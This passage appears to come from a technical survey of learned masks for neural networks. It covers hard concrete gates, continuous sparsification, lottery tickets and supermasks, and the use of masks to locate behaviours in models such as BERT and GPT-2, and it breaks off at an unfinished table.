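All the randomness comes from u, which does not depend on log α, so for a given u the program can calculate how a small change in log α would change the gate and therefore the loss. This slope is zero when clipping has set the gate to 0 or 1, but other draws of u give the same part a gate between 0 and 1, where the slope is not zero.

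The penalty does not require any random draws, because the probability that a gate is nonzero has an exact formula. The gate is zero when s is at most 0.1/1.2, or 1/12. Working back through the sigmoid, this happens when

log u − log(1 − u) ≤ β log(−γ/ζ) − log α

For a uniform u, the probability that log u − log(1 − u) is at most some number is the sigmoid of that number. The probability of the opposite event is therefore

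P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

With the usual settings, −γ/ζ is 1/11, whose logarithm is −2.40. Multiplying by 2/3 gives −1.60, so the formula becomes sigmoid(log α + 1.60). The sum of these probabilities over all the parts is the expected number kept. The objective is the average task loss plus λ times that sum.

After training, Louizos and colleagues removed the noise and used a fixed gate:

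ẑ = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · sigmoid(log α) − 0.1))

For three values of log α, the formulas give:

| log α | P(z = 0) | P(0 < z < 1) | P(z = 1) | P(z ≠ 0) | Noise-free gate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| +3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 |

At a location of −3, the part is still present in a fifth of the training draws, although the final network leaves it out. The noise-free gate is exactly 0 when the location, log α, is below about −2.40 and exactly 1 when it is above about 2.40. Locations in between still give fractions, such as the 0.5 in the table, so a researcher who wants a list of neurons may still need a cut-off. Chang and colleagues used both Network Slimming and hard concrete gates to search for the neurons responsible for memorized text, and other researchers have placed such gates on the connections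 between parts.

One gate can also control a group of weights, such as all those leaving a neuron. Louizos and colleagues tried this on a small network that classified handwritten digits, with 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. The pruned network kept 219 pixels, 214 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, and had an error of 1.4%.

### Choosing the penalty or the size

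The digit network was pruned unevenly partly because of how Louizos and colleagues penalized each group. They multiplied λ by the number of weights that a gate controlled, so removing a pixel avoided the penalty on 300 weights, while removing a neuron in the last hidden layer avoided it on only ten. When they set a separate λ for each layer, the network kept 266 pixels and, in its two hidden layers, 88 and 33 neurons, with an error of 1.8%. The choice of λ therefore affects which parts a mask keeps as well as how many.

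Engineers usually find a suitable λ by trial and error. Liu and colleagues tried three values, each ten times the last, and compared the accuracy on held-out images. Zhuang and colleagues searched for settings that gave a desired reduction in arithmetic, which typically took about five shortened training runs. Some researchers start with a small λ and raise it gradually, so that the penalty does not close gates before the network has learned to use the parts they control.

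An engineer who knows the desired size can make the penalty adjust itself, using a technique called Lagrange multipliers. If K is the expected number of parts kept and K* is the target, the objective becomes

L + λ · (K − K*)

Gradient descent updates the gates to lower this quantity, while gradient ascent updates λ to raise it. Suppose the target K* is 20 neurons and the gates currently keep K = 35 on average. With a step size of 0.001, λ rises by 0.015 at each step, which increases the penalty for keeping each neuron. If K falls to 15, λ drops by 0.005 at each step, and the penalty decreases. When K reaches the target, λ stops changing. Implementations often add (K − K*)² times a second multiplier to pull K more strongly towards the target.

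A target size fixes the expected number of nonzero gates during training, so the actual number can differ slightly once the noise is removed. It also means the researcher chooses the mask's size, which they might have wanted to learn from the method. With a target of 20, the mask will contain about 20 neurons whether the behaviour needs 5 or 500. With a fixed λ, the size can vary with the behaviour, but it also depends on how much loss the researcher will accept to remove one part.

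### Continuous sparsification

Random gates have costs of their own. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, point out that the output for the same input can change drastically from one draw to the next, and that the final network uses a mask unlike those it saw in training. Their alternative, continuous sparsification, involves no random draws. Each part has an adjustable number s, and its mask value is

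m = sigmoid(r · s)

where the sharpness r is the same for every part and grows during training. At r = 1, a part with s = 0.1 has a mask value of 0.52, and a part with s = −0.1 has a value of 0.48. At r = 10, the values are 0.73 and 0.27. At r = 500, the sharpness that Savarese and colleagues found sufficient in their experiments, a computer cannot distinguish the first value from 1, and the second is about 2 × 10⁻²². The penalty is λ times the sum of the mask values, which approaches the L0 penalty as the values approach 0 and 1.

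The gradual change lets gradient descent begin with a smooth problem and move towards the yes-or-no problem. But as r grows, the slope of the sigmoid almost vanishes for any part whose s is not close to zero, so early decisions become hard to reverse. When Savarese and colleagues wanted to remove more weights, they set r back to 1 and trained for another round. They also reset s for the weights still in the network but left it low for the suppressed weights, so that a new round mainly removed more.

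Savarese and colleagues report better results than magnitude pruning and earlier L0 methods on several image classifiers, including ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their method does not set the sparsity directly, so it does not solve the problem of choosing λ.

### Learned masks against magnitude pruning

The more elaborate methods were not always worth the effort. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran over 4,000 experiments on two networks that were large for the time, a transformer that translated English into German and the image classifier ResNet-50. They compared magnitude pruning with L0 training, which put a hard concrete gate on each weight, and with variational dropout, which learns how much random noise each weight can tolerate. They removed between 50% and 98% of the weights and trained every version of a network for the same number of steps.

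On translation, L0 training and variational dropout produced the best models at low and moderate sparsity, but magnitude pruning was best at high sparsity. Training with magnitude pruning was also 1.24 times as fast as L0 training. The learned methods gained no large advantage from being able to remove a different share of weights from each layer, while magnitude pruning removed the same share from every layer.

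L0 training failed on ResNet-50. Across hundreds of runs, the network either kept its accuracy and lost no weights, or became sparse and did no better than random guessing. One possible reason, according to Gale and colleagues, is that the gates are random during training but noise-free in the final network. A weight can be zero in some training draws but nonzero in the final network, so a model that looked sparse during training could turn out not to be. After some changes to the training schedule and to how much it removed from the first and last layers, magnitude pruning reached 76.52% accuracy with 80% of the weights gone, compared with 76.69% for the unpruned network.

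These findings seem to conflict with those of Sanh and colleagues, who found magnitude pruning worst at high sparsity and best at low sparsity, but the training differed. Gale and colleagues trained their networks on one task from scratch, so the size of a weight reflected that task. Sanh and colleagues adapted a model whose weight sizes came from earlier, general training. Localization is closer to Sanh and colleagues' setting, but more extreme. If the weights stay frozen, magnitude pruning ranks them identically for every behaviour, so it cannot locate any of them. A learned mask can at least depend on the examples, although the failure on ResNet-50 suggests that the optimization may not find a good one.

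Gale and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two architectures and could not try every setting. They also trained the weights and gates together. Learning a mask over frozen weights is a different problem, since the remaining weights cannot adapt when others are removed.

### Learned masks on language models

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) later applied the same techniques to a much larger language model in *Sheared LLaMA*, reducing a seven-billion-weight LLaMA 2 model to 2.7 and 1.3 billion weights. They put hard concrete gates on whole layers, attention heads, neurons and the dimensions of the residual stream, and used Lagrange multipliers to reach a model shape chosen in advance. They then trained the smaller models on about 50 billion further tokens. These models outperformed open models of similar size that other groups had trained from scratch, and producing them took about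 3% of the computation. Because of the further training, their performance does not show how well the masks alone preserved the original model.

*MaskLLM* (2024), by Fang, Yin and colleagues, gives a better indication, because it kept the weights frozen. It learned masks that keep two weights in every group of four, which can be done in six ways. For each group, the method learns a probability for each of the six options, using a smooth random choice that extends the concrete distribution from two options to six. On LLaMA 2 with seven billion weights, the learned masks gave a perplexity of 6.72 on WikiText, compared with 5.12 for the full model and 10 or more for leading methods that prune by scores. Learning the masks required a long optimization on a large amount of text, whereas SparseGPT and Wanda need only a small sample.

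Researchers are still divided over whether to use random gates. The 2026 method of Huang and colleagues masks whole heads and neurons in frozen language models. Like continuous sparsification, it is deterministic. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) instead used smoothed coin flips to search for a "winning lottery ticket", a sparse subnetwork already present in a network's random starting weights.

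## What a mask can do in a network that has not been trained

The phrase "lottery ticket" covers two different claims about untrained networks, and both are easy to confuse with the claim behind ordinary pruning:

| Claim | Weights under the mask | Training after masking |
|---|---|---|
| A trained network contains a small subnetwork that works | Trained | None, or some to repair damage |
| An untrained network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained alone | Random | Full training |
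| An untrained network contains a subnetwork that already works | Random | None |

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a subnetwork can be trained alone, and the strong lottery ticket hypothesis is that one works without any training of its weights. The strong version matters more for localization because localization methods also learn a mask over frozen weights.

### Subnetworks that can be trained alone

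Engineers had found that a pruned network usually reached lower accuracy than the original if they trained it from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the pruned structure needs the particular random weights it started with. Their procedure was:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each layer, or 10% in the output layer.
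4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Train this subnetwork, and return to step 3 to make it smaller.

They called the result a winning ticket if it reached at least the original network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

Their smallest network had 266,000 weights and classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard image collection. Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights, so seven rounds left about 21%. This subnetwork reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% earlier than the full network did. Accuracy was highest with 13.5% of the weights left, more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. After 15 rounds, with 3.6% left, training speed and accuracy had returned to the full network's level.

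Frankle and Carbin then kept the masks but drew new random weights, and the benefit disappeared. With 21% of the weights left, the winning ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the re-initialized version and was half a percentage point more accurate. The weights kept by the mask moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not simply started close to their final values. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found that subnetworks trained well with new starting values as long as each weight kept its original sign, even if all the weights in a layer had the same size.

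The procedure was less reliable on larger networks. On VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate (the size of the training steps) unless they raised the rate gradually from zero at the start of training. Another group had reported that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from new random values. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, and found that the original values mattered only at higher sparsity. Zhou and colleagues note that the original procedure does not work for ResNet on ImageNet.

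*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes later work that resets the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. This is a weaker claim, since a slightly trained network has already learned something from the data. The survey also covers two 2020 studies of BERT. One found subnetworks in the pretrained model that could be trained on one task and transferred to other tasks. The other found subnetworks in fine-tuned BERT that performed as well as the whole model. Subnetworks of the same size from elsewhere in the model did worse, but even the worst could be trained to a useful level.

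Both studies of BERT began with pretrained weights, so they are not evidence about random ones. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) went back to random weights. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on Wikipedia text and could remove up to 60% of its weights without harming its predictions much.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pretrained language models contain many subnetworks suitable for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and that a random subset of the weights reliably works if it is large enough. If almost any large enough subset can learn a skill, finding one that can is not evidence that the skill is located in that subset.

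### Supermasks

Zhou and colleagues also asked why it helps to set the pruned weights to zero. Many of the weights removed by magnitude pruning had been moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero moves them in the same direction as training would. When they froze the pruned weights at their starting values instead, the networks generally did worse, except at high sparsity. When they froze at zero only the pruned weights that had moved towards zero, the networks did at least as well as with the original procedure.

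If masking has some of the same effect as training, it should also improve an untrained network. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance. Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of one, made a mask that selected the copy's largest weights, and applied the mask to the original random weights. Accuracy rose to nearly 40%, and to about 80% when they favoured weights that had also kept their sign during training. They named masks that lift an untrained network above chance "supermasks".

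They then learned the mask directly, with the random weights frozen. Each weight stayed in with its own probability, which gradient descent adjusted. In one version they also multiplied the remaining weights in each layer by the total number of weights divided by the number kept, so that keeping half of them doubled their size. Test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Network | Mask from a trained copy | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
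|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, fully connected | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional layers | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Learning a mask did almost as well as training the weights, though the figures for the masks are the best over several levels of sparsity and so are biased slightly upward.

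Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the random draws with edge-popup. This method learns scores as movement pruning does and keeps a fixed percentage of the weights in each layer, but never changes their values.

"What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?" describes a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights. The mask kept 20.6 million of them, left at their random values. This subnetwork classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Training the whole Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%. Matching ResNet-34 depended on using random weights that had the same size within each layer and differed only in sign. With normally distributed weights, accuracy was 67.95%.

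On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights remain. Accuracy also rose when they widened the random network without increasing the number of weights kept, so having more weights to choose from helped.

### Why a large random network contains a smaller trained one

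Ramanujan and colleagues give a rough argument for why good subnetworks should exist. Suppose each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of matching a given trained network closely enough. If there are S subnetworks and they are independent, the probability that none matches is (1 − q)^S. With q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and S = 10¹⁰², this is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But the subnetworks share weights, so they are not independent, and the argument is not a proof.

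Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, supplied a proof for networks whose nonlinear function is σ(a) = max(0, a). The proof builds the target network one weight at a time. Suppose a target neuron adds up several terms, one of which is wx, where w is positive. The random network needs a way to produce this term from the input x. Take a random neuron in an extra layer, with an incoming weight a from x and an outgoing weight b, and mask out all its other incoming weights. It contributes

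b · σ(ax)

A ReLU neuron with input weight a and output weight b contributes b·max(0, ax) to the output. If a and b are both positive, this equals abx for positive x and zero otherwise. If both are negative, it equals abx for negative x and zero otherwise. Adding one neuron of each kind, each with a product ab close to w, gives approximately wx for every x. For a negative w, the two weights of each neuron need opposite signs.

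Suppose w is 0.5, the product must be within 0.01 of it, and the random weights are uniform between −1 and 1. Each random neuron then has about a 0.35% chance of being a suitable positive one and the same chance of being a suitable negative one. The chance that 2,000 random neurons include at least one of each is about 99.8%. The mask keeps those two and removes the rest.

Repeating this for every weight reproduces a whole layer, and stacking such layers reproduces the network. Each target layer takes two layers of the random network, so the random network has to be twice as deep. It also has to be much wider, but Malach and colleagues proved that the required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and the desired precision. The number of weights the subnetwork keeps is within a constant factor of the number in the target.

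Later proofs reduced the required width by approximating each target weight w with a sum of several random products instead of a single one. Twenty random numbers have about a million subset sums, so even a small pool is likely to contain a combination close to w. The number of spare neurons needed then grows with log(1/error) instead of 1/error.

Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended the proof to attention. An attention head computes how much weight one position gives another by multiplying their vectors by two matrices, called the query and key matrices. The result depends only on the product of these matrices, so masking two wide random matrices can approximate that product without extra layers. In a small test, the approximation error followed the curve 0.8 · e^(−0.06n), where n is the width of the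 random matrices, which gives 0.04 at a width of 50 and 0.002 at a width of 100. The proof for complete transformers leaves out their normalization layers, so it does not strictly cover the language models in use.

These proofs show that a good mask exists, but they do not give a practical way to find it for a new task. Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient method can be guaranteed to find the best mask in general. Such a method would also solve the hard problem of finding the best weights for a small network.

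### Random transformers and newer search methods

Experiments have found useful masks in random transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built every layer of a translation model from the same set of random weights, with a different mask for each layer. The model scored 29.45 on a standard translation benchmark using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. A version that was only partly random, because it used a pretrained table of token vectors, scored 34.14, or 98% of the score of a small trained transformer.

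Otsuka and colleagues used edge-popup on versions of GPT-2 with random weights. When they made the query and key weights about 2.8 times larger, as their theory suggested, the masked models had a lower loss on Wikipedia text, approaching that of trained models.

*Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* uses gates that closely resemble hard concrete gates, which makes it especially relevant to localization. Each gate is a learned number plus normally distributed noise, clipped between 0 and 1, and training adds an L0 penalty. With the weights frozen at random values, the method removed 90.5% of a Wide ResNet-50 and reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Swin-T, an image transformer, it removed half the weights and reached 80%, compared with 87% for the trained model.

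Edge-popup requires the percentage of weights to keep in each layer to be chosen in advance. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding one dummy score for every real weight and keeping the top half of all the scores. A layer can then keep anything from none to all of its weights, depending on how many dummies are in the top half.

Christopherson and colleagues tested double-scoring on a small random network that classified pictures of clothing. With 90% of the weights removed, double-scoring reached 78.0% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%, a slight gain at equal sparsity. Random masks of the same sparsity gave 8.9%. Christopherson and colleagues also learned masks by movement pruning, which trains the weights as well, and then put the original random weights back, so that only the mask remained from training. Those subnetworks still reached 76.3%.

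### How a mask can create a behaviour

If a masked random network can classify clothing or translate German, the ability must have come from the choice of mask, because the network was never trained to do either. A mask learned over a trained network could create an ability in the same way. For example, a researcher might learn a mask over the frozen weights of a language model and find that the resulting subnetwork identifies ungrammatical sentences with 95% accuracy. The model may already have used those weights to judge grammar, or learning the mask may have produced a new grammar classifier from weights that the model uses for other things.

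Testing the subnetwork on new sentences does not settle the question, because the masked random networks were also tested on new examples. The fact that the weights were trained does not settle it either, since training may only give the search better weights to choose from. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work, Piggyback, that used masks to adapt one trained network to several other tasks.

A similar objection applies to probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activations. A probe may succeed by learning the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Nikoulina and colleagues accept the objection but argue that comparisons between models remain informative if the probes have equal capacity.

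The worry is smaller when the mask has few adjustable values. A choice among N options carries log₂N bits, so a mask over the 266,000 weights of the small MNIST network can carry up to 266,000 bits. That is more than the 199,000 or so bits needed to record the correct labels of all 60,000 training images. Choosing 100 neurons out of 10,000 carries about 803 bits, far too few to record the labels.

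Some behaviours take very little information to specify. A language model with a perplexity of 10 on a passage needs about 3.3 extra bits per token to reproduce it exactly, or 166 bits for 50 tokens. Counting bits therefore cannot rule out that a mask of 100 neurons created the recitation of a short text, although a search might never find such a mask.

Masking whole neurons also limits the search, because it can only select from the responses neurons already have, whereas masking single weights can change what a neuron responds to. Malach and colleagues proved that, in a random network with one hidden layer, masking neurons is about as powerful as training only the output weights. It is much weaker than masking single weights and cannot efficiently reproduce even one neuron with arbitrary weights. But the proof covers only random neurons. Trained neurons already respond to useful features,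 so selecting among them may achieve considerably more.

The most direct check is to learn a mask in the same way on a random network of the same shape, using the same examples and keeping the same number of parts. If the masked random network does as well as the masked trained one, the mask is not evidence that the trained network had the behaviour. Researchers have run a control of this kind on BERT by resetting its encoder layers.

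This comparison is fair only if the random weights have a suitable scale. Ramanujan and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when the weights were drawn in some other common ways, and the GPT-2 experiments were similarly sensitive. A control could fail just because its weights were badly scaled, which would make the result on the trained network look more convincing than it is. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would avoid part of this problem because it keeps their sizes.

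If masking works much better in the trained network than in the untrained one, the trained weights contributed something the mask could not supply alone. They may have contributed only general features that the mask combined in a new way. Testing whether the model itself relies on the selected parts still requires removing them.

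## From making models smaller to locating a behaviour

Localization uses the same search methods as pruning, but under different conditions. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) describes a software library for this, which offers hard concrete gates and continuous sparsification, with magnitude pruning as a baseline. The researcher freezes the trained weights and adjusts only the mask, since changing the weights would change the model under study. The researcher also does not retrain the network afterwards, because the remaining weights could relearn a behaviour that the mask had destroyed. The examples used to fit the mask show only the one behaviour, and the result is the mask itself.

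The mask also needs to end at exact zeros and ones, because fractional values could rescale the weights and so change the function the network computes (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020, *Are Neural Nets Modular?*).

### Keeping a behaviour or making it fail

A researcher can look for a few parts that produce the behaviour on their own:

minimize over m:  L(m) + λ · (number of parts kept)

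This is the pruning objective with narrower data, so L(m) is now the loss on examples of the behaviour alone. Or the researcher can look for a few parts whose removal makes the behaviour fail:

minimize over m:  S(m) + D(m) + λ · (number of parts removed)

S(m) measures how much of the behaviour remains in the masked network, and D(m) measures the damage to everything else. Without D(m), the search could eliminate the behaviour by removing something that every output depends on. The first objective locates the behaviour in the parts that the mask keeps, and the second locates it in the parts that the mask removes.

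The two objectives can return different sets. Suppose a network has four parts, a, b₁, b₂ and c. The behaviour needs a and either b₁ or b₂, and everything else the network does needs a and c. Let L be 0 when the behaviour works and 1 when it fails, so S = 1 − L. Let D be 0 when everything else works and 1 otherwise, and let λ be 0.1.

| Set of parts | Cost of keeping only this set | Cost of removing this set |
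|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| b₁ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| a and b₁ | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| b₁ and b₂ | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| a, b₁ and b₂ | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The best set to keep is a with either b₁ or b₂, and the best set to remove is b₁ with b₂. The kept set is sufficient for the behaviour, but it includes a, which is not specific to this behaviour, and omits one of the duplicates. The removed set is necessary and specific because it contains both duplicates and excludes a, but it cannot produce the behaviour without a.

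Duplicates also make the removal search harder to start, because removing b₁ alone raises the objective above its value when nothing is removed. If random masks remove b₁ and b₂ with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the slope of the average objective with respect to q₁ is 0.1 − q₂, so gradient descent raises q₁ only if q₂ is already above 0.1. If both probabilities start below 0.1, the search would end up removing neither duplicate.

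### Correct answers or the model's own answers

The loss L(m) can compare the subnetwork's output with the correct answers or with the output of the full model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 paper, keeps the two apart: *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) has one score for how well a circuit performs a task, and another, called faithfulness, for how closely it replicates the model. A common measure of the match is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

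KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

where p is the full model's probability for each possible output and q is the subnetwork's. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer by adding up votes from two attention heads, and the sigmoid of the total is the probability of the right answer. On one question, head 1 contributes +3 and head 2 contributes −1. On another, head 1 contributes +1 and head 2 contributes −3. The totals are +2 and −2, so the full model gets the second question wrong. With a penalty of 0.1 for each head kept, the average costs are:

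| Heads kept | Right answers | Label loss | KL from full model | Label loss + penalty | KL + penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 1 of 2 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| Head 1 | 2 of 2 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Head 2 | 0 of 2 | 2.18 | 0.43 | 2.28 | 0.53 |
| Neither | Undecided | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

A mask trained on correct labels drops head 2, and the resulting subnetwork beats the full model. A mask trained to match the model keeps both heads. The first mask would be misleading in a study of how the model reaches its answers, because head 2 causes one of those answers.

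Something similar happens in real models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a search for the parts of GPT-2 that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right name is Mary. An early version of the search tried to maximize the right name's score minus the other name's score. This difference was 3.55 for an existing circuit for the task, but it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 across the subnetworks in a single run. The paper recommends KL divergence as the least flawed of the measures it tested.

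Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, argue that both goals are valid and should have separate scores. They start from

f = (circuit's preference − preference with everything ablated) / (model's preference − preference with everything ablated)

where each preference is again a difference in scores between two answers. A circuit with f = 1 prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. They compute f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, so a circuit with f = 1.4 raises it. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and the same circuit adds 0.4 to the distance at that size. As *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains, CPR rewards parts that help the model, while a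 CMD of 0 means no difference from it.

One method Mueller and colleagues tested learns a mask to preserve the model's own behaviour. On the sentences about Mary and John, its CMD for GPT-2 was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits and 0.02 for the best method. It was less competitive on CPR, as expected, because its training doesn't reward leaving out parts that work against the right answer.

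### Subnetwork probing

The label loss was the natural choice for one of the earliest uses of masks on language models. BERT has no output for grammatical categories, so researchers usually test whether it represents grammar by training a probe on its activations. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, learned a mask instead. They froze BERT's weights, added a small classification head, and trained it together with hard concrete gates on labelled examples to look for a subnetwork that performed the task. The penalty λ stayed at zero for the first quarter of training, rose steadily over the next half and then remained constant.

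In the main experiments each gate controlled a column of 768 weights. Cao and colleagues call such a column a neuron, although the columns are not confined to the feed-forward blocks. They tested three tasks:

- Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
- Dependency parsing finds the word that each word depends on and names the relation between them.
- Named entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organizations.

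For comparison, they trained a probe with one hidden layer, and they also fine-tuned all of BERT's weights. They then repeated everything on two damaged copies of BERT. In one they reset the encoder (the stack of layers) to random values but kept the trained table of word vectors, and in the other they reset both. A good probe should do well on the trained model and badly on the copies. The scores, out of 100, were:

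| Task | Copy of BERT | Subnetwork | Trained probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Trained | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
| | Encoder reset | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | Everything reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | Trained | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Encoder reset | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | Everything reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Named entity recognition | Trained | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
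| | Encoder reset | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | Everything reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

The subnetwork beat the probe on the trained model in all three tasks. On the damaged copies, its advantage is less uniform than Cao and colleagues suggest in their summary. When everything was reset, the subnetwork learned much less than the probe in named entity recognition and slightly less in parsing, but slightly more in part-of-speech tagging. When only the encoder was reset, the two methods were within about a point of each other on every task.

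The most useful figure is how much training the encoder raises the score. In parsing, it raised the subnetwork's score by 32.55 points and the probe's by 22.56, which is good evidence that the trained layers contain information about sentence structure. In part-of-speech tagging, it raised the subnetwork's score by only 5.86 points. Many words nearly always belong to the same category, so the word vectors and the newly trained parts can account for most of the accuracy. A mask that scores 93.39 on this task is weak evidence of where BERT computes parts of speech, because a mask over random layers scores 87.53.

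The classification head accounts for some of these scores. For part-of-speech tagging, it has a trained weight for each combination of BERT's 768 output coordinates and the dataset's 17 categories, or about 13,000 weights. In another of the paper's results, each gate controlled a whole matrix, so the mask consisted of only 72 yes-or-no choices. It still scored highly on tagging and parsing, while the probe's scores had already fallen sharply at about 20,000 bits. The comparison is fair because both methods had a head, but the 72-bit figure excludes what the head learned. Training the head alone on the unmasked model would separate its contribution from the mask's.

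The head also makes it harder to connect the mask to BERT's own behaviour, because it can learn to extract information that BERT never uses when it predicts words. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* later adapted the method to avoid this problem for behaviours that a language model already shows in its choice of the next token. The adapted version drops the head, compares the masked model's output with the full model's, and replaces removed activations with ones from an altered input instead of zeros.

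Cao and colleagues found that the masks for different tasks tended to keep weights in different layers. They raised λ as far as they could while staying within 10% of the fine-tuned accuracy, then counted the attention weights left in each layer. The subnetwork for part-of-speech tagging was lowest, followed by parsing and then named entity recognition, the same order that earlier work had found with probes. In the copy with a random encoder, the remaining weights were spread evenly over the layers, so the order came from BERT's training rather than the method.

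### Skills that fine-tuning adds

If a model has acquired a skill by fine-tuning, a researcher can compare its weights before and after. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, used a mask that chooses between the two values of each weight:

weight used = m · (fine-tuned value) + (1 − m) · (pretrained value)

Grafting transplants a few fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model. The search for a small set of weights that gave a low task loss started from those that had moved furthest during fine-tuning, then adjusted the mask that selects the weights over 100 steps.

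"Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models" reports results for RoBERTa fine-tuned on 13 tasks. Grafting copies a small set of fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model. With the larger of two training sets, grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 92.3% with full fine-tuning and 92.4% with grafting. On QNLI, where it judges whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7% with grafting.

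The grafted model was as accurate as the fine-tuned model but behaved differently. On SST-2, the two models gave different labels for about one review in twenty. The grafted model was also better calibrated, with a calibration error (the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers) of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the fine-tuned model. The mask was trained on task performance, so it did not have to reproduce the fine-tuned model's overconfidence.

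The graft locates what fine-tuning changed, while all the other weights keep their pretrained values and still contribute. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead, the model had no skill left without retraining, even in subnetworks that kept 90% of the weights. Small grafts worked after fine-tuning with SGD, the plainest form of gradient descent, but not after single-task fine-tuning with AdamW, a widely used variant, unless an L1 penalty discouraged changes to the weights.

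The researchers also trained one model on eight datasets at once and learned a separate mask for each. The weights selected for different tasks overlapped very little, and a graft for one task helped only that task and a few related ones. The masks for two sentiment datasets overlapped more than most pairs did. For the two paraphrase datasets, MRPC and QQP, the weights selected for MRPC improved performance on QQP, but those selected for QQP did not improve performance on MRPC.

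### Masks for the same operation

If masks find real divisions in a network, the masks for different skills should overlap little. Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a network uses the same weights when it performs the same operation twice. They trained networks to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each pair of numbers had its own inputs and outputs. They then froze the weights and learned one mask on the first sum and another on the second.

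The masks shared few weights. To check that the selected weights were really needed, they also inverted each mask, removing the weights it had kept and keeping those it had removed. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for a feed-forward network and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes its input step by step:

| Network | Test | Mask for first sum | Its inverse | Mask for second sum | Its inverse |
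|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
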